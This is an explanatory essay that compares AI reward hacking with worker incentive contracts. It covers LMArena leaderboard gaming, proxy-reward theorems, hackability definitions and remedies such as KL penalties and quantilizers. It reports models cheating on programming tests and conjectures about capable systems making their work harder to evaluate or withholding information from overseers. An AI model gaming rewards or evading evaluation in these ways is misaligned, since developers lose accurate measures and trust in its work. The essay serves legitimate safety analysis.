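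New votes remove luck from the score but leave real differences in how much voters like each version. LMArena considers helping developers find their best model a purpose of the leaderboard. Whether this also serves the public depends on how well the votes reflect quality. The public benefits if a version wins because it is more accurate, but if it wins because it is more flattering, the developer has used the leaderboard to find the version that best exploits voters' weakness for flattery, and further voting will confirm its lead.

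Meta's entry shows how this can mislead people. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 model was "customized" to appeal to human preferences. They then added the publicly available version separately.

The two sides also disagree about whether access was fair. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured companies knew about private testing, and they found no academic laboratory using it. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could take part. Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its own product.

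Private testing also gives developers more of the users' questions, which they can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that the gain is not evidence of how real users would vote, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The researchers note that results on ArenaHard and the Arena have a correlation of 98.6 per cent, but this figure comes from existing models and could fall once developers train on this kind of data. The experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on one benchmark without becoming much more useful elsewhere.

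LMArena responded by saying that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would label the score provisional until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. A later policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is identical to the one they will release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit on private versions and publication of every score. The operators defended their approach by saying that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison argues that this encourages gaming, because a developer can try dozens of versions and the public never sees the other scores.

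## How far trained systems resemble people under contract

A garment worker on piece rates and an AI system in training both respond to a measure that somebody else designed. When Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies on two reward models, each policy moved towards the faults that its reward model scored highly. The more closely the parts of a contract match the parts of training, the more contract theory can explain about such systems.

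| Under a contract | In training |
|---|---|
| Price per unit of a measure | Weight of one component in the reward |
| Limited time and energy | Limited computation, model capacity or answer length |
| Incomplete contract | Misspecified reward |
| Intrinsic motivation | Habits from earlier training |

### Contracts with gaps

An *incomplete contract* leaves the agent's required action or reward unspecified in some circumstances. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that contracts and reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Nobody can think of every case, and covering the known ones takes effort. Some terms are useless because no court could verify them, much as some rewards are useless because no known technique can train a system on them. Principals also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to learn more and revise the terms later.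 The paper concludes that misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best imperfect reward.

The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A person paid by the box would walk around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but law and custom add implied terms. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed.

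A designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but breaking one is sometimes right, for instance if the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think listing a community's norms would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and treat that condemnation as a cost.

Language models have since made it much easier to predict what people will object to, because their training texts contain a great deal about it. But a model that predicts an objection may still not treat it as a reason against acting. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), which Hadfield co-wrote, still regards language-model training as an incomplete contract that needs support from social norms and law. It also describes a model as implicitly accepting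 or rejecting the contract, where rejection means that the model's output doesn't converge on what the principal wanted. This takes the comparison too far, because a worker who turns down a job has compared it with her alternatives, whereas a failed training run may only mean that the developers chose poor settings.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask model to self-driving cars. Designers can measure speed well but considerate driving badly, so they may need to reward speed less than they could. The paper also suggests a counterpart to letting the agent keep everything the work brings in. The designers of a system that labels photographs on a social network could reward it partly for the network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. But that reward, like a mechanic's pay in company shares, would depend mostly on luck.

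### Running down what the reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose reward covers only some of the things its principal values, all of which draw on the same limited resources. If the system's optimisation converges, every attribute the reward omits ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could give up a little more of that attribute to gain something the reward covers.

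One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and add the four together. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and the reward covers only revenue and engagement.

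| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The site improves at first because revenue and engagement were scarce, then becomes worse than when it started. In the multitask model, the worst an agent can do to an unmeasured task is stop doing it. This system can also use up what was already there, like an employee who wears out the firm's machines.

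Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, the eventual loss can be arbitrarily large. Any change to the world must become impossible or undesirable if taken far enough, which holds, for example, if each attribute becomes less valuable relative to its cost as it grows. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low. The damage in the table is limited because values can't fall below zero, but well-being might have no such floor if an online community can turn abusive. The theorem also describes optimisation that continues to the end, whereas a system that stopped at the best point would have done only good.

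The first of two proposed remedies is to have the system leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, though, this would stop all progress, because diversity and well-being already take up nearly all the resources. The system would also have to identify all the omitted attributes, and the list of them is long and unknown.

The other remedy is to keep revising the reward to cover whatever is currently most worth increasing, given the resources required. On the website, this means rewarding revenue and engagement until all four values reach 5, and then switching the system off. This works if the system doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for people to react. Soviet managers held back output because they expected planners to revise their targets, but the system in this model pursues each new reward without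 looking ahead.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether a designer can choose a proxy that is safe no matter how a system optimises it. They call a proxy *hackable* if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because a robot that switches from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning the attic gains proxy reward while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because the robot can't increase the number of rewarded rooms it cleans by switching to a plan that leaves fewer rooms clean in total.

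This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the kitchen every day earns no proxy reward and has a true value of 1 a day. Cleaning only the attic, on one day in ten, averages 0.1 a day on both measures. Switching from the kitchen to the attic therefore raises the proxy reward but cuts the true value by 90%.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can adjust its probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This holds even if the system considers only nearly optimal policies. If the system must choose from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, though it may be hard to find. Language models are closer to the first case, since training adjusts the probability of each word they might write.

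The theorem shows only that a harmful change exists, not that training would lead to it. A robot rewarded for cleaning the attic and the bedroom would probably learn to clean both every day, and might never try cleaning one of them only occasionally. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", but still conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting either the available policies or the optimisation, unless designers stop optimising rewards altogether.

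*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The definition applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. This is close to the shirt owner's question of whether hurried work leaves him worse off than careful work. By this standard, the policies that Wang, Du and colleagues trained were not hacking their rewards, because the gold reward ended higher than it started.

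### A multitask model for AI systems

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model more directly. An AI system divides a fixed amount of effort between several qualities of its work, such as accuracy and clarity. It behaves as if each quality had the weight

**λ·r + (1 − λ)·w**

where w is the quality's value to the principal and r is its weight in the reward, which is zero for a quality that the evaluation misses. The share of the system's motivation that comes from the reward is λ, and the rest comes from aims it has internalised.

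Suppose a system divides one unit of effort between two qualities, each worth 1, and the amount of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. Half of the system's motivation comes from the reward, which puts a weight of 1 on the first quality only, and the other half comes from what the qualities are worth. The system then gives the first quality a weight of ½·1 + ½·1 = 1 and the second a weight of ½·0 + ½·1 = ½. With square roots, the best division of effort is proportional to the squares of the weights, 1 to ¼, so the system spends 0.8 on the first quality and 0.2 on the second.

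| Share of motivation from the reward | Effort on rewarded quality | Effort on the other | Value to principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Wang and Huang prove that if the evaluation misses even one quality and the reward has any influence, the principal gets less than the ideal value. They conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

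The proof does not fully support this conclusion. In the example, the system neglects the second quality and the principal loses 5 per cent of the ideal value. That is effort substitution, but if it counts as hacking, so does the result of almost any imperfect incentive. The proof also compares the result with an ideal, whereas a developer wants to know whether the system is better than it was before training.

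The fixed budget makes the reward look worse than it is. If total effort can't grow, a reward can only shift it between qualities, and the best reward weight in the example is zero. The model also assumes that the system's internalised aims already rank the qualities exactly as the principal does. Developers train systems because neither assumption holds. If training increased total effort by 12 per cent, with the same 80–20 split, the value would exceed 1.41. If it multiplied effort by 2.5, even the neglected quality would get 0.5, as in the ideal case.

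Wang and Huang predict which qualities a system will favour by dividing the system's weight on each quality by the principal's. They call the result a distortion index, and state that a rewarded quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. The example contradicts this, because the first quality has an index of 1 but gets an effort of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Even if a reward weight of 0.5 lowered its index to 0.75, it would still get 0.69. Whether a quality gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities.

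Wang and Huang also argue that tools make hacking worse. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred tools form 4,950, and each pair may introduce a new way for the work to go wrong. If evaluators can't keep up, the share of qualities they cover falls towards zero, and Wang and Huang infer that hacking grows without limit. But if the example had a hundred equally valued qualities and the reward still put a weight of 1 on just one, that quality would get 3.9 per cent of the effort instead of 1 per cent, and the principal would lose only 0.5 per cent of the ideal value. A much stronger reward would do much more damage, so the share of qualities covered can't predict the harm on its own.

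One reply to the argument about tools is that an evaluator can judge the finished work as a whole. Wang and Huang answer that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator. This is doubtful, since a wage is also a single number and can depend on many things. In the example, a system rewarded for the sum of both qualities would divide its effort evenly. However, a single score lets a system offset weakness in one quality with strength in another, and it doesn't show which part of the work was at fault.

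They accept that the result is weaker when qualities are related. Better reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so a reward for accuracy may improve coherence too. Their most alarming claim is a conjecture, supported by a partial argument, that a sufficiently capable system would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate. The argument assumes that evaluation never becomes more effective as systems become more capable, but developers can use more capable systems as evaluators.

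### Where the comparison breaks down

A contract pays someone who already has interests and habits, while training changes the agent. The sewer can return to careful work once the piece rate ends, but a trained system keeps the behaviour that earned reward, even where nobody is rewarding it. This makes gaming more likely outside the original task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as highly generalisable, and the Llama models that learned to cheat on programming tests also misbehaved in unrelated situations.

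Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note, however, that human agents arrive with aims of their own, whereas a designer chooses an AI system's aim, so the system starts with no self-interest to overcome. A conflict arises only if the designer chooses badly or the training goes wrong. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that training never fully achieves even the stated objective, because models have limited capacity, data is finite and the search for good settings is imperfect. A system may therefore fail to exploit a flaw in its reward, or learn something the designer neither rewarded nor wanted.

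An employer who raises a piece rate has to compensate workers for less certain pay and less pleasant work, and those who dislike the scheme can quit. A developer faces neither constraint when strengthening a reward, which makes gaming more likely. Uncertain rewards are also less useful in training, because the coin toss that encouraged a cautious agent to balance two tasks has no such effect on a system trained to maximise its average reward.

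Unlike an employer, a developer can impose penalties larger than any worker could pay, and can correct a reward without negotiating. Ordinary training also gives a system little reason to perform badly now to get an easier target later. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a more capable system might behave strategically, for instance by withholding information so that people leave its reward unchanged.

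Training also searches for shortcuts much more widely than a person could, and with less effort. A mechanic has to think of a way to sell useless repairs, find customers who will believe him and overcome any shame. Reinforcement learning tries a huge number of actions and reinforces those that score well, whether or not a person would have thought of them. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel so effectively that it broke the simulator. This wider search makes gaming more likely, although training can reinforce only what the system happens to try.

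Developers can reduce gaming by inspecting the reward and testing copies of the system, which employers can't do with people. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats reward design as a game in which the designer moves first and allows for the system's response. *reward-lens* (2026) describes software that computes a version of Wang and Huang's index, which is high for qualities that the reward model barely distinguishes. Inspection works only for qualities that somebody has thought to test. If the test cases don't include honesty, for example, the software gives honesty the worst possible score, whatever the reward model has learned.

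Copying a system also makes it easy to separate tasks. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, model a developer who gives copies of one system different rewards and combines their work. Each copy has limited computation, and the rewards can refer only to broad features of the output. They show that no single reward can elicit certain outputs.

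Suppose a developer wants a reading list with five specialised history papers and five specialised economics papers, but can reward only "history" and "economics". A specialised paper scores 1 on its own subject, and a paper on economic history scores 0.8 on both. The list the developer wants scores 5 on each subject, while ten papers on economic history score 8 on each. So one copy of the system will never produce the list the developer wants, however the developer weights the two subjects. Two copies, each rewarded for one subject, will produce it between them. The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model could separate tasks in the same way, but had to hire a second person.

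The habits a system learned in earlier training correspond to a worker's intrinsic motivation. A language model may explain an answer clearly because earlier training made this habitual, even if the current reward doesn't measure clarity. Such habits make gaming less likely at first, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system does so much damage partly because it has none. But they are less secure than a worker's pride, which performance pay may weaken, because further training directly changes the parameters that produce them.

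### What corresponds to a fixed wage

The closest counterpart to paying a fixed wage is to rely on the system's earlier training, without any training on the measure. This makes sense only if the system already does the work reasonably well.

A developer who wants a weaker incentive can't simply halve the reward. For a worker, a lower piece rate covers less of the burden of extra effort. For a system without such a burden, the same answers still score highest. The penalty for drifting from the starting model can take the place of that burden. If the developer charges c per unit of KL divergence, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by

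**e^(difference in reward / c)**

Suppose a model initially chooses a padded answer over a concise one 20 per cent of the time, and padding earns 1 extra point of reward in training. If the penalty for departing from the model's initial behaviour has a weight of 1, the best policy pads 40 per cent of the time. If the weight is 0.2, the best policy pads 97 per cent of the time. Halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the weight of the penalty.

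*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several other proposals for limiting optimisation. One is Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which ranks the actions an ordinary system might take by their proxy reward and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth. A harmful action is then at most ten times as likely as it would be under the ordinary system. This limits both the damage from a bad proxy and the benefit from a good one.

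Stopping training early is simpler. On the recommendation website, it could leave all four values at 5, which is better than either the starting point or the end. Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't know in advance where further optimisation will start to do harm, so they want a limit on how far anyone optimises general-purpose systems. Their argument is weaker when a developer can check a gold reward during training and stop when it no longer rises. But a gold reward can omit the same things as the proxy. On the website, one that left out diversity and well-being would keep rising until both were gone. An employer can avoid the similar problem of deciding how large a bonus is too large by paying a contractor a fixed wage.
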